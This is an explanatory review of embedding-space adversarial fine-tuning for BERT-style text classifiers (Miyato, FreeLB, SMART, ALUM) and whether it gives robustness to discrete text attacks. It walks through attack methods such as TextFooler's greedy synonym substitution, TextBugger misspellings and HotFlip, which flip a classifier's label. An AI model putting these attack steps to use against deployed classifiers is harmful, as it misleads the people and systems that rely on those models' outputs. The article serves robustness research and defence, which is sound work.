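# Does embedding-space adversarial fine-tuning make language models robust to discrete text attacks?

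## Embeddings, token-level attacks and adversarial training

A language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Developers fine-tune it for a particular task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, by training it further on labelled examples. Fine-tuned models do well on ordinary text, but small changes of wording that would not mislead a human reader can reverse their answers. A common remedy is adversarial training, which alters each input in the way most likely to make the model err and trains it to answer correctly anyway.

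Embedding-space adversarial training leaves the text unchanged and alters the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a model looks up for each piece of text before processing it. FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT all use this method, and their papers report mainly higher benchmark scores. An attacker can change only the text, and training a model to withstand shifted vectors may not make it robust to changed words.

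### From a review to a label

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use the review "Perfect performance by the actor" as an example in *TextAttack*, their paper on a software library for attacking language models. The classifier is BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name. Many of the experiments on this subject use it.

BERT first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into parts. In an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), "lossless" becomes "loss" and "less". All five words of the review are common, so each is one token. BERT also adds a marker at the start and another at the end, for a total of seven tokens.

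The model then looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is that token's embedding, and in BERT-base, the smaller standard version, it contains 768 numbers. The review is now a grid of 7 by 768 numbers, 5,376 in all. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) writes this as X = VZ, where Z records which token stands at each position, V is the table, and X is the resulting grid of embeddings.

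BERT then adds to each embedding a vector for the token's position and another for the token's sentence. Twelve layers mix information between positions, and a small classification layer uses the final vector at the front marker to compute a probability for each label. For this review, it gives the positive label a probability of 99%.

After the embedding lookup, the model processes only numbers. Words with similar spellings or meanings have similar representations only to the extent that the embedding table and later layers make them similar.

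### Attacks on the text

Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the same model label the review negative with 100% confidence. This is a token-level attack, which changes the text itself by replacing, inserting, deleting or misspelling words. It is also a feasible edit, meaning that an attacker can type it and a human reader would still consider the original label correct.

A simple search finds such edits. The best-known version is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019).

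1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and note how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Without "perfect" the review expresses no opinion at all, so that word presumably comes out on top. The attack leaves function words such as "by" and "the" alone.
2. **Try substitutes.** Collect up to 50 near-synonyms of the top-ranked word. Discard those with a different part of speech, and those that shift the meaning of the whole sentence too far according to an automatic similarity score. Run the model on every version that remains.
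3. **Stop when the label flips.** If several versions flip it, return the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, keep the substitute that lowered the model's confidence most and move on to the next word.

The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a choice, and it requires only the model's output probabilities. On film reviews averaging 20 words, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about a sixth of the words. Much of that drop was due to the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

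These edits are mostly feasible. In a sample of film reviews, human judges gave the original and altered text the same label 92% of the time. But the automatic checks let some bad substitutes through. One replaced "show" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing someone the ransom money.

Other attacks follow much the same plan and differ chiefly in the substitutes they use:

- **TextFooler** takes synonyms from a set of word vectors built to place words of similar meaning close together.
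- **TextBugger**, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), mixes near-synonyms with misspellings, so that "foolish" may become "silly" but also "folish", "fooilsh", "f oolish" or "fo0lish".
- **BERT-Attack**, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), takes words that BERT itself predicts from the surrounding context. These fit the sentence but need not be synonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack has to filter out antonyms with a dictionary.

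Misspellings work mainly because they change how a word is tokenised. "Folish" is not a common word, so the tokeniser splits it into different tokens from "foolish", with different embeddings. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists this sensitivity to tokenisation among the main differences between attacks on text and attacks on images. Other attacks work on whole sentences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who paraphrase the input or add a distracting sentence to it.

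### Training against the worst case

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Zhu and colleagues apply it to embeddings:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

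X is the grid of embeddings for one training text Z, and y is the correct label. The perturbation δ is a second grid of the same shape, which the procedure adds to X number by number. The model f has adjustable parameters θ. The loss L is small when the model gives y a high probability and large otherwise.

The size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm). The perturbation ball is the set of all perturbations whose size is at most the radius ε. In the formula, "max" selects the most harmful perturbation in the ball, 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over the training data 𝒟, and "min" adjusts the parameters to lower that average. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

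Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step a few times:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

δₜ is the perturbation after t steps. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of δ grows, and dividing g by its length keeps only its direction. The step size α sets how far to move in that direction. The projection Π leaves the result unchanged if it is inside the ball and otherwise shrinks it to the surface.

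Suppose the radius is 0.10, the current perturbation has size 0.08, and the step size is 0.05. If the gradient points in the same direction as the current perturbation, the step increases the perturbation's size to 0.13, and the projection multiplies every entry by 0.10/0.13, or about 0.77. After the last step, training updates the model's parameters to lower the loss at X + δ. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and FreeLB makes further use of these passes.

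Mądry and colleagues point out that if the worst-case loss is small, no perturbation in the permitted set can fool the model on the training data. The method also gave useful robustness on new images. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a harder set of small photographs. But the guarantee covers only perturbations in the permitted set. For images, they chose a set meant to capture what looks the same to a viewer. For text, the set is a ball around a grid of embeddings, and whether it includes the edit from "perfect" to "spotless" depends on the embedding values in the lookup table and the ball's radius.

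### Why gradients can move embeddings but not words

The attacker changes words, but PGD cannot be run on them directly because words are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them, as Alzantot and Sharma (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. An entry in an embedding can go from 0.31 to 0.32, and the gradient indicates whether that helps the attack, but no token lies a tenth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless".

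An attack can instead perturb a word's embedding and then convert the result back to a word. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020) notes that a perturbed embedding need not correspond to any valid word, and rounding to the nearest one causes other problems. Alzantot and Sharma object that swapping in neighbouring words without regard to syntax produces odd-looking sentences. Neighbours can also have the wrong meaning. *TextBugger* reports that some sets of word vectors place "better" right beside "worst" because the two words appear in similar contexts.

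Gradients can still guide a text attack. HotFlip, which Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) describe in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, uses them to estimate which replacement token would do the most damage, then makes that replacement. The output always consists of real tokens, however, so each change is discrete.

Another problem is that distance is easy to measure between two images but not between two sentences, as the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) observes. Counting changed words is not enough. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) points out that inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A small radius in embedding space is therefore a proxy for "same meaning". Zhu and colleagues assume that keeping δ small preserves the meaning and leaves the right answer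 unchanged.

### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Three numbers recur in the experiments, and a worked example in TextAttack's documentation, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, shows how they are related. In the example, an attack that misspells words runs on 200 film reviews. The model misclassifies 43 of the original reviews, so the attack skips those and tries the other 157. It succeeds on 128 and fails on 29.

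| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share correct on unattacked text | 157 / 200 | 78.5% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that turn a right answer wrong | 128 / 157 | 81.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | Share still correct after the attack | 29 / 200 | 14.5% |

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. A training method that raises clean accuracy will therefore slightly raise accuracy under attack even if attacks succeed as often as before, so it helps to look at the attack success rate as well.

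Definitions of the success rate also vary. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides successful attacks by all the test examples, which would turn the 81.5% above into 64%. Results also depend on the limits that experimenters place on the attacker. BERT kept 12.5% accuracy on a set of news articles when Jin and colleagues attacked it with TextFooler. It kept 19.1% in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which capped the share of words the attack could change, among other things.

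Embedding-space methods became known for their results on GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks assembled by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018). The tasks include classifying the sentiment of film reviews, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples, and a system's overall score is its average over the tasks. Nobody has edited the test sentences to fool the system under test, so a GLUE score is in effect a measure of clean accuracy (a few tasks use correlations instead). Zhu and colleagues' report that FreeLB raised BERT-base's GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 is therefore evidence about performance on ordinary text.

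### The question and three answers

Practitioners still use these methods to try to make models robust. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a logical reasoning competition, added FreeLB to test its model against grammatical noise and irrelevant premises. Its reported result is the competition's ranking score, 57.53. A method that needs less compute got the same score, and the team then used that method for its larger model. The ranking score cannot show whether the model would withstand an attacker.

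So does embedding-space adversarial fine-tuning make language models robust to discrete text attacks? The literature supports three different answers:

- **It does**, because an adversary that can shift embeddings freely is, in the words of Zhu and colleagues, "strictly stronger" than one confined to real text.
- **It only improves accuracy**, because small shifts in embedding space smooth the model's behaviour around ordinary inputs without resembling anything an attacker would type.
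- **It does when the perturbations have the right size and shape**, a view that draws support from the finding of Li, Xu and colleagues that a larger search region made FreeLB much more resistant to word substitution.

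## How embedding perturbation began in semi-supervised text classification

Adversarial training had been applied mainly to images before Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) first applied it to word embeddings, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They perturbed the embeddings during training to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not to protect them against attackers. Semi-supervised classifiers learn from a limited set of labelled examples and a larger set of unlabelled ones.

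### The classifier and its normalised embeddings

Their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a running summary of 1,024 numbers. After the last word, a small hidden layer turns the summary into a probability for each label. They first pretrained the LSTM and its embeddings as a language model on the labelled and unlabelled text. The baseline also had this pretraining, so pretraining does not explain the gains reported below.

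If perturbations have a fixed size, training can lower the adversarial loss by scaling up the embeddings, without the model learning anything about the text. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the weights that the next layer applies to them by 100. Predictions on ordinary text stay the same, but a perturbation of size 5 has a hundredth of its former effect.

Miyato and colleagues closed this escape route by normalising the embeddings:

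$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here vₖ is the embedding of word k, and fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training examples. The calculation runs separately for each entry of the vector, so every entry has mean zero and variance one over the training text. If the embeddings grow a hundredfold, so does their standard deviation, and dividing by it cancels the growth. Normalisation did not improve accuracy by itself. On IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, the baseline's error rate was 7.39% with normalisation and 7.33% without.

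Normalisation also makes the radius easier to interpret. IMDB reviews average 239 words and each word's embedding had 256 entries, so a typical review is represented by about 61,000 numbers. Their squares average roughly one, which gives the input an L2 norm of about 247. A radius of 5, which worked well on IMDB, is therefore about 2% of the input's norm.

### Finding the perturbation in one step

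Let s be the normalised embeddings of a text laid end to end, and let θ̂ be the model's current parameters, held constant while the perturbation is computed. The adversarial perturbation is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s;\hat\theta)$$

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the probability of the correct label y fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. The formula treats the log-probability as a linear function of the embeddings near s, in which case the most harmful perturbation goes directly against the gradient for the full length of the radius. Unlike PGD, the formula uses only one gradient computation, and it needs no projection because the result always lies on the surface of the perturbation ball. Training then minimises the ordinary loss at s plus the loss at s + r_adv.

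Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss, because in a space with this many dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient.

### The virtual version for unlabelled text

The one-step formula requires the correct label. Virtual adversarial training replaces the label with the model's own prediction, so it can also use unlabelled text. It adds this penalty for each text:

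$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s+r_{\text{v}};\theta)\big], \qquad r_{\text{v}}=\underset{\|r\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s+r;\hat\theta)\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. If the model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive and the worst perturbation lowers that to 60%, the penalty is about 0.23. The penalty does not depend on the review's true label.

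Finding r_v takes an extra trick, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, set out in full. With no perturbation the two distributions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. The method therefore relies on curvature:

1. **Approximate the divergence.** Near zero it is about ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst direction is the one with the greatest curvature, the dominant eigenvector of H.
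2. **Take a tiny random step.** Computing H would be too expensive, so the method picks a random direction d and moves a very small distance ξ along it.
3. **Compute the gradient there.** It is approximately ξHd. Multiplying d by H stretches it most along the dominant eigenvector, so the gradient points closer to the worst direction than d did.
4. **Rescale the gradient to length ε.** Repeating steps 2 and 3 would improve the estimate, but a single round was enough for good results.

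The procedure requires at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training. In Miyato, Maeda and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits, it reduced the error rate from 1.11% to 0.64%, while random perturbations reduced it to 0.84%.

### Error rates on ordinary text

Miyato and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets. The figures are error rates on unaltered test text for the standard one-directional LSTM.

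| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (electronics reviews) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

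IMDB has 25,000 labelled training reviews, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 test reviews. Virtual adversarial training removed about 370 of the baseline's roughly 1,850 test errors. Its error rate about matched the best earlier result, 5.94%, from a more elaborate model that read each review in both directions.

Part of this gain did not depend on choosing harmful directions. Randomly perturbing the labelled reviews lowered the error rate only to 7.20%, but randomly perturbing both labelled and unlabelled reviews lowered it to 6.78%. The second reduction was about two-fifths as large as the one from virtual adversarial training.

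On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training did worse than the baseline. The dataset had fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets, averaging 20 words, and Miyato and colleagues added 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. In their slides, they suggest that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the loss on labelled text and spread wrong labels. The penalty rewards stable predictions, so a model can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer for a text's embedding and every allowed perturbation of it.

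### How "good" and "bad" moved apart

The training also changed the embedding table. Pretraining had placed "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar contexts. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", after "great" and "decent". Random perturbations moved it only to sixth place, while adversarial training moved it to 19th and virtual adversarial training to 21st. "Good" fell from fourth-nearest neighbour of "bad" to 36th under both adversarial methods.

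The distances changed less than the rankings. With adversarial training, the cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.361 to 0.463, while the distances from "great" to its 15 nearest neighbours fell from 0.244–0.399 to 0.159–0.331. Miyato and colleagues explain that adversarial training prevents a small change from inverting a sentence's meaning, which pushes apart words with the same grammatical role but different meanings.

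This pattern could plausibly help against an attacker who swaps synonyms, since the swap would now move the embedding less. But Miyato and colleagues did not run such an attack.

### Regularisation rather than defence

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" proposed embedding perturbation only as regularisation, meaning a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The paper described the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. It did report the loss under embedding perturbations on the IMDB test set, where virtual adversarial training kept the loss low while ordinary adversarial training eventually overfitted. That test covered only bounded changes to the embeddings and did not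 include reviews with edited text.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues soon tested the method against edits to the text itself. In *HotFlip* (2017), they adapted it to a news classifier that reads individual characters, then attacked the classifier by changing up to 10% of the characters in each article.

| Training | Error rate on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
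| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip's character changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Perturbing the embeddings helped more than adding random typos, but the attack still worked on seven articles in eight. The models in the last row had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on the same kind of edit that the attacker used.

Word substitution gave a similar result. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) ran two attacks that replace words with similar ones, Genetic and PWWS, in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. On IMDB, an ordinarily trained LSTM kept 1.0% accuracy under Genetic and 0.2% under PWWS. Miyato-style training raised these figures to 20.1% and 11.7%. A convolutional network gained more, rising from 7.0% to 36.7% under Genetic and from 11.3% to 46.2% under PWWS. On a task of judging whether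 one sentence follows from another, the gains were only 1.3 to 6.4 percentage points. So a method designed as a regulariser produced some robustness to text attacks, but the attacks still brought accuracy below 50% in all of these tests.

### Perturbations that point towards words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, wanted perturbations that people could read. They allowed each embedding to move only along directions towards other words:

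$$r^{(t)}=\sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}, \qquad d_k^{(t)}=\frac{w_k-w^{(t)}}{\|w_k-w^{(t)}\|_2}$$

The vector w⁽ᵗ⁾ is the embedding of the word at position t, wₖ is the embedding of another word in the vocabulary, and dₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the unit vector pointing from the first toward the second. The weights α determine how far to move in each direction. The method finds the most harmful weights with the same one-step formula as before. To save computation, it uses only the ten nearest words at each position.

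Sato and colleagues expected this restriction to cost accuracy. It mostly did not:

| Dataset | Baseline error | Any direction | Towards words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

On DBpedia, the restricted method was slightly worse than no adversarial training. On grammatical error detection, the two kinds of perturbation scored about the same, 42.28 and 42.26, against a baseline of 39.21. The radius was 15 for the restricted method and 5 for the original, but the two are not comparable because the first limits the weights and the second limits the shift itself.

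The restricted perturbations were much easier to interpret. Sato and colleagues interpreted each one by taking the word with the largest weight at each position. In a positive review, their method produced a perturbation from "better" towards "worse". For the original method, the closest matching direction in the same review was from the end-of-text marker towards "Analyze". They also turned some perturbations into working attacks by replacing a single word. For example, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped a prediction from negative to positive.

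But a readable perturbation may not be a feasible edit. Replacing "better" with "worse" can change the correct label, and a model shouldn't be trained to ignore that difference. The perturbed embedding also doesn't usually match a word, because the perturbation mixes up to ten directions. Since the weights can be negative, it may even move an embedding away from a neighbouring word. When Sato and colleagues used only the best direction, which looks more like a real substitution, the IMDB error rate was 6.64%, and most of the advantage over the baseline disappeared. Dong and colleagues object that the method still confines perturbations to a ball, which often fits the set of possible substitutes poorly. Sato and colleagues printed examples of successful attacks but did not report how often attacks succeeded or whether their training reduced that rate.

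Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, brought the perturbations a little closer to real edits. They moved word embeddings only in directions towards nearby words, then discarded the smallest shifts so that only a few words in each text changed.

### What later methods kept

Most later work returned to unrestricted perturbation directions. Zhu and colleagues describe FreeLB's formulation as analogous to Miyato's, but with several gradient steps instead of one. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presented ALUM, which kept both the virtual loss and the single step. *SMART* (2019) credits its smoothness penalty to Miyato.

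Later work used normalisation less consistently. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) kept it to stop the embeddings from growing, and also scaled the radius to the size of the input so that long sentences did not get proportionally smaller perturbations. FreeLB dropped it, although its training can still update the embedding table. Fine-tuning is short, so the embeddings may have little time to grow, but Zhu and colleagues do not give this as their reason.

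He, Liu and colleagues (2020) brought normalisation back in *DeBERTa*, this time to stabilise adversarial training. Embedding lengths vary between words and between models, so a fixed radius can be a large shift for one word and a small one for another. They found that this variation grew in models with billions of parameters and made adversarial training unstable. They reported that normalising the embeddings before perturbing them substantially improved the fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, though they used the technique only on their 1.5-billion-parameter model.

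Some later work is also less cautious than the original about relating embedding noise to real text. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) perturbs the embedding layer during fine-tuning, changing each entry by at most 0.0001. According to the paper, this noise can be interpreted as realistic edits, such as swapping two words or deleting a character.

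## How FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT work

FreeLB, SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT, all published in 2019 or 2020, aim to make large pretrained models more accurate or more robust. FreeLB trains the model to give the correct label even when the input embeddings shift. SMART and ALUM penalise any change in the model's prediction under a small shift, whatever the correct label is. InfoBERT adds two terms from information theory to the training loss, and can be used with FreeLB or without any perturbation. Most of the experiments use BERT or RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text.

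### FreeLB: training at every ascent step

PGD makes several passes through the network to find a harmful perturbation, then trains only on the last one. Each of those passes could also supply a gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, but PGD discards it. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps these gradients. It processes each batch of training texts as follows:

1. **Start from noise.** Draw every entry of the perturbation δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε, then divide by √N, where N is the number of entries in the grid. The result always lies inside the perturbation ball.
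2. **Run the model** forward on X + δ and backward from the loss. The backward pass yields one gradient for the parameters and another for the perturbation.
3. **Store the parameter gradient.** Add 1/K of it to a running total, and leave the parameters alone for now.
4. **Move the perturbation.** Take one PGD step of length α and project the result back into the ball.
5. **Update once.** After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, change the parameters using the running total.

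This procedure approximately solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M_0+M_1+\dots+M_{K-1}}{K}\right],\qquad M_t=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where 𝓘ₜ contains the perturbations that t steps can reach, meaning those within αt of the random start and no larger than ε. The effect resembles training on a batch K times as large, with each text appearing at several distances from its original embeddings. In their code release, *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe these copies as "diversified adversarial examples within different radiuses".

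FreeAT, an earlier method from image recognition, updated the model's parameters after every ascent step, so each perturbation was computed for an outdated version of the model. FreeLB avoids this by updating the parameters only after all K passes.

Dropout causes a similar problem. It switches off random units in the network on each pass, so successive ascent steps would attack slightly different networks. FreeLB selects the units once and reuses that selection for all K passes. Reusing the selection accounted for about half of FreeLB's improvement on CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical. RoBERTa-large had a median score of 67.57 with ordinary fine-tuning, 69.31 with FreeLB and fresh dropout, and 71.12 with FreeLB and reused dropout.

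FreeLB perturbs only the token embeddings and leaves the position and sentence vectors unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each task. On eight of the nine GLUE tasks, the best settings were a radius of 0.15 to 0.6, a step size of 0.025 to 0.15, and a K of 2 or 3. For the ninth, a small pronoun-resolution task (WNLI), they used a radius of only 0.01.

These settings make FreeLB less adversarial than it looks. The last ascent step in the published algorithm has no effect because no training pass follows it. With K = 2, which Zhu and colleagues used for the four largest tasks, the model trains on one randomly perturbed copy of each text and one copy moved a single step in a direction that increases the loss.

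The random part is also large. When the grid has thousands of entries, noise drawn in this way almost always has a size close to ε/√3. For SST-2, the film-review task, the radius was 0.6 and the step size 0.1. The perturbation therefore starts at about 0.35, and the one ascent step that counts adds 0.1 nearly at right angles to it, bringing it to about 0.36. In a space with this many dimensions, the random start would almost never let perturbations reach the radius when the steps are too short to get there, although Zhu and colleagues say that it can. An implementer can avoid the issue by setting the starting noise separately, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) did when they ran FreeLB for *InfoBERT*.

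### One FreeLB update in numbers

Suppose each embedding is a single number instead of 768, and a two-token text has the embeddings X = (0.20, 0.30). The classifier has two parameters, θ = (3, 4). It multiplies each embedding by its parameter and adds the results, which gives a score of 1.8. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns that score into a probability of 85.8% for the positive label, which is the correct label. Let the radius be 0.15, the step size 0.10 and K = 3.

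The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and it rises when either embedding falls. Its gradient with respect to the perturbation points in the direction (−3, −4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives (−0.6, −0.8), so each ascent step adds (−0.06, −0.08). In a real network, the direction would change from step to step.

For the random start, suppose the two draws are 0.085 and −0.028. Dividing them by √2 gives δ₀ = (0.060, −0.020).

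| Pass | Perturbation | Size | Perturbed input | Probability of correct label | Loss | Parameter gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.060, −0.020) | 0.063 | (0.260, 0.280) | 87.0% | 0.139 | (−0.034, −0.036) |
| 2 | (0.000, −0.100) | 0.100 | (0.200, 0.200) | 80.2% | 0.220 | (−0.040, −0.040) |
| 3 | (−0.047, −0.142) | 0.150 | (0.153, 0.158) | 74.8% | 0.290 | (−0.038, −0.040) |

The noise in the first pass happened to make the text easier, since the loss on the unperturbed text is 0.153. The first ascent step raised the loss above that value. The second moved the perturbation to (−0.060, −0.180). Its size of 0.190 exceeds the ball's radius of 0.150, so the projection multiplied both entries by 0.150/0.190, or about 0.79.

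The three parameter gradients average (−0.037, −0.039). With a learning rate of 1, far higher than in practice, the update changes the parameters from (3, 4) to (3.037, 4.039). Ordinary fine-tuning would have used the gradient at the unperturbed text, (−0.028, −0.043). In a real model, the embedding table is also one of the parameters, so the update changes it too.

### SMART: penalising changed predictions

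The *SMART* paper addresses overfitting. A pretrained model has hundreds of millions of parameters, a fine-tuning dataset may have a few thousand examples, and aggressive updates can fit those examples at the expense of everything else. SMART limits this with two penalties, one on sensitivity to small perturbations and one on how far each update moves the model's predictions. At update t it minimises

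$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)+\lambda_s\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta)\big)+\mu\,\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\tilde{\theta}_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labels, where xᵢ denotes the embeddings of text i. The second is the smoothness penalty, weighted by λₛ, and the third is the Bregman proximal term, weighted by μ.

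Both penalties use a symmetrised divergence, ℓₛ(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). If the probability of the positive label drops from 90% to 60%, this divergence is 0.54, while KL(P‖Q) alone is 0.23. When the model outputs a number instead of a label, SMART uses the squared difference.

The smoothness penalty is close to Miyato's virtual adversarial loss, but it measures perturbations by their largest entry, which mathematicians call the infinity norm. Every number in the grid can therefore move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. A training step works as follows:

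1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every entry of the embeddings, since the divergence has no gradient without it.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence between the predictions on the original and noisy embeddings. Divide it by its largest absolute entry and multiply by 0.001.
3. Add the result to the noisy embeddings, then clip every entry to within 0.00001 of its original value.
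4. Compute all three terms of the objective, and update the parameters once with Adam, a standard optimiser.
5. Update the running average θ̃, which the proximal term uses.

The largest entry of the ascent step is a hundred times the radius, so all entries with gradients above a few per cent of the largest are clipped to the same maximum size. The perturbation keeps the signs of the gradient but loses most of the differences in size between its entries.

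The perturbation is also tiny. If every embedding entry of a 30-token text in RoBERTa-large moved by the full 0.00001, the perturbation's Frobenius norm would be about 0.0018. The smallest radius FreeLB used on its eight main tasks was 0.15, more than 80 times as large.

The proximal term involves no perturbation. It compares the current model's predictions on the original embeddings with those of a model whose parameters are a running average:

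$$\tilde{\theta}_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde{\theta}_{t-1}$$

The average starts at the pretrained parameters, so early in training the term keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour. The term compares predictions, so the parameters can change freely as long as the outputs stay about the same. The momentum β is 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards. SMART sets μ to 1 and chooses λₛ from 1, 3 and 5.

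The running average is essential with these settings because SMART takes only one gradient step per update. If the term compared the model with its own latest parameters, the two sets of predictions would be identical at the start of that step, ignoring random differences from dropout. The divergence would have zero gradient, and the term would have no effect. The average lags behind the model, so their predictions differ and the term can pull the model towards the average.

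Adversarial perturbation therefore can't explain all of SMART's gains. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another with only 2,500 training examples, BERT-base scored 63.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71.2% with SMART. Without the smoothness penalty, it still scored 70.8%. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, where removing it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%. Removing the proximal term instead lowered accuracy only to 85.4%.

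### ALUM: perturbing embeddings during pre-training

ALUM keeps a smoothness penalty and drops the proximal term. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,l\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\,l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),f(x;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, α is the weight of the penalty, not a step size. ALUM differs from the other methods mainly in that it can apply the penalty during pre-training, when the model learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden tokens, as well as during fine-tuning. FreeLB and SMART perturb embeddings only during fine-tuning.

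A loss that compares predictions suits pre-training because more than one word can fit a blank. In "the actor gave a ___ performance", the hidden word may be "perfect", but "superb" would fit equally well. A FreeLB-style loss would train the model to predict "perfect" at every point near the original embeddings. ALUM's penalty only trains it to keep the probabilities it assigns to words about the same at those points. Liu and colleagues found that a heavy penalty helped in pre-training, so they set its weight, α, to 10 there and to 1 in fine-tuning.

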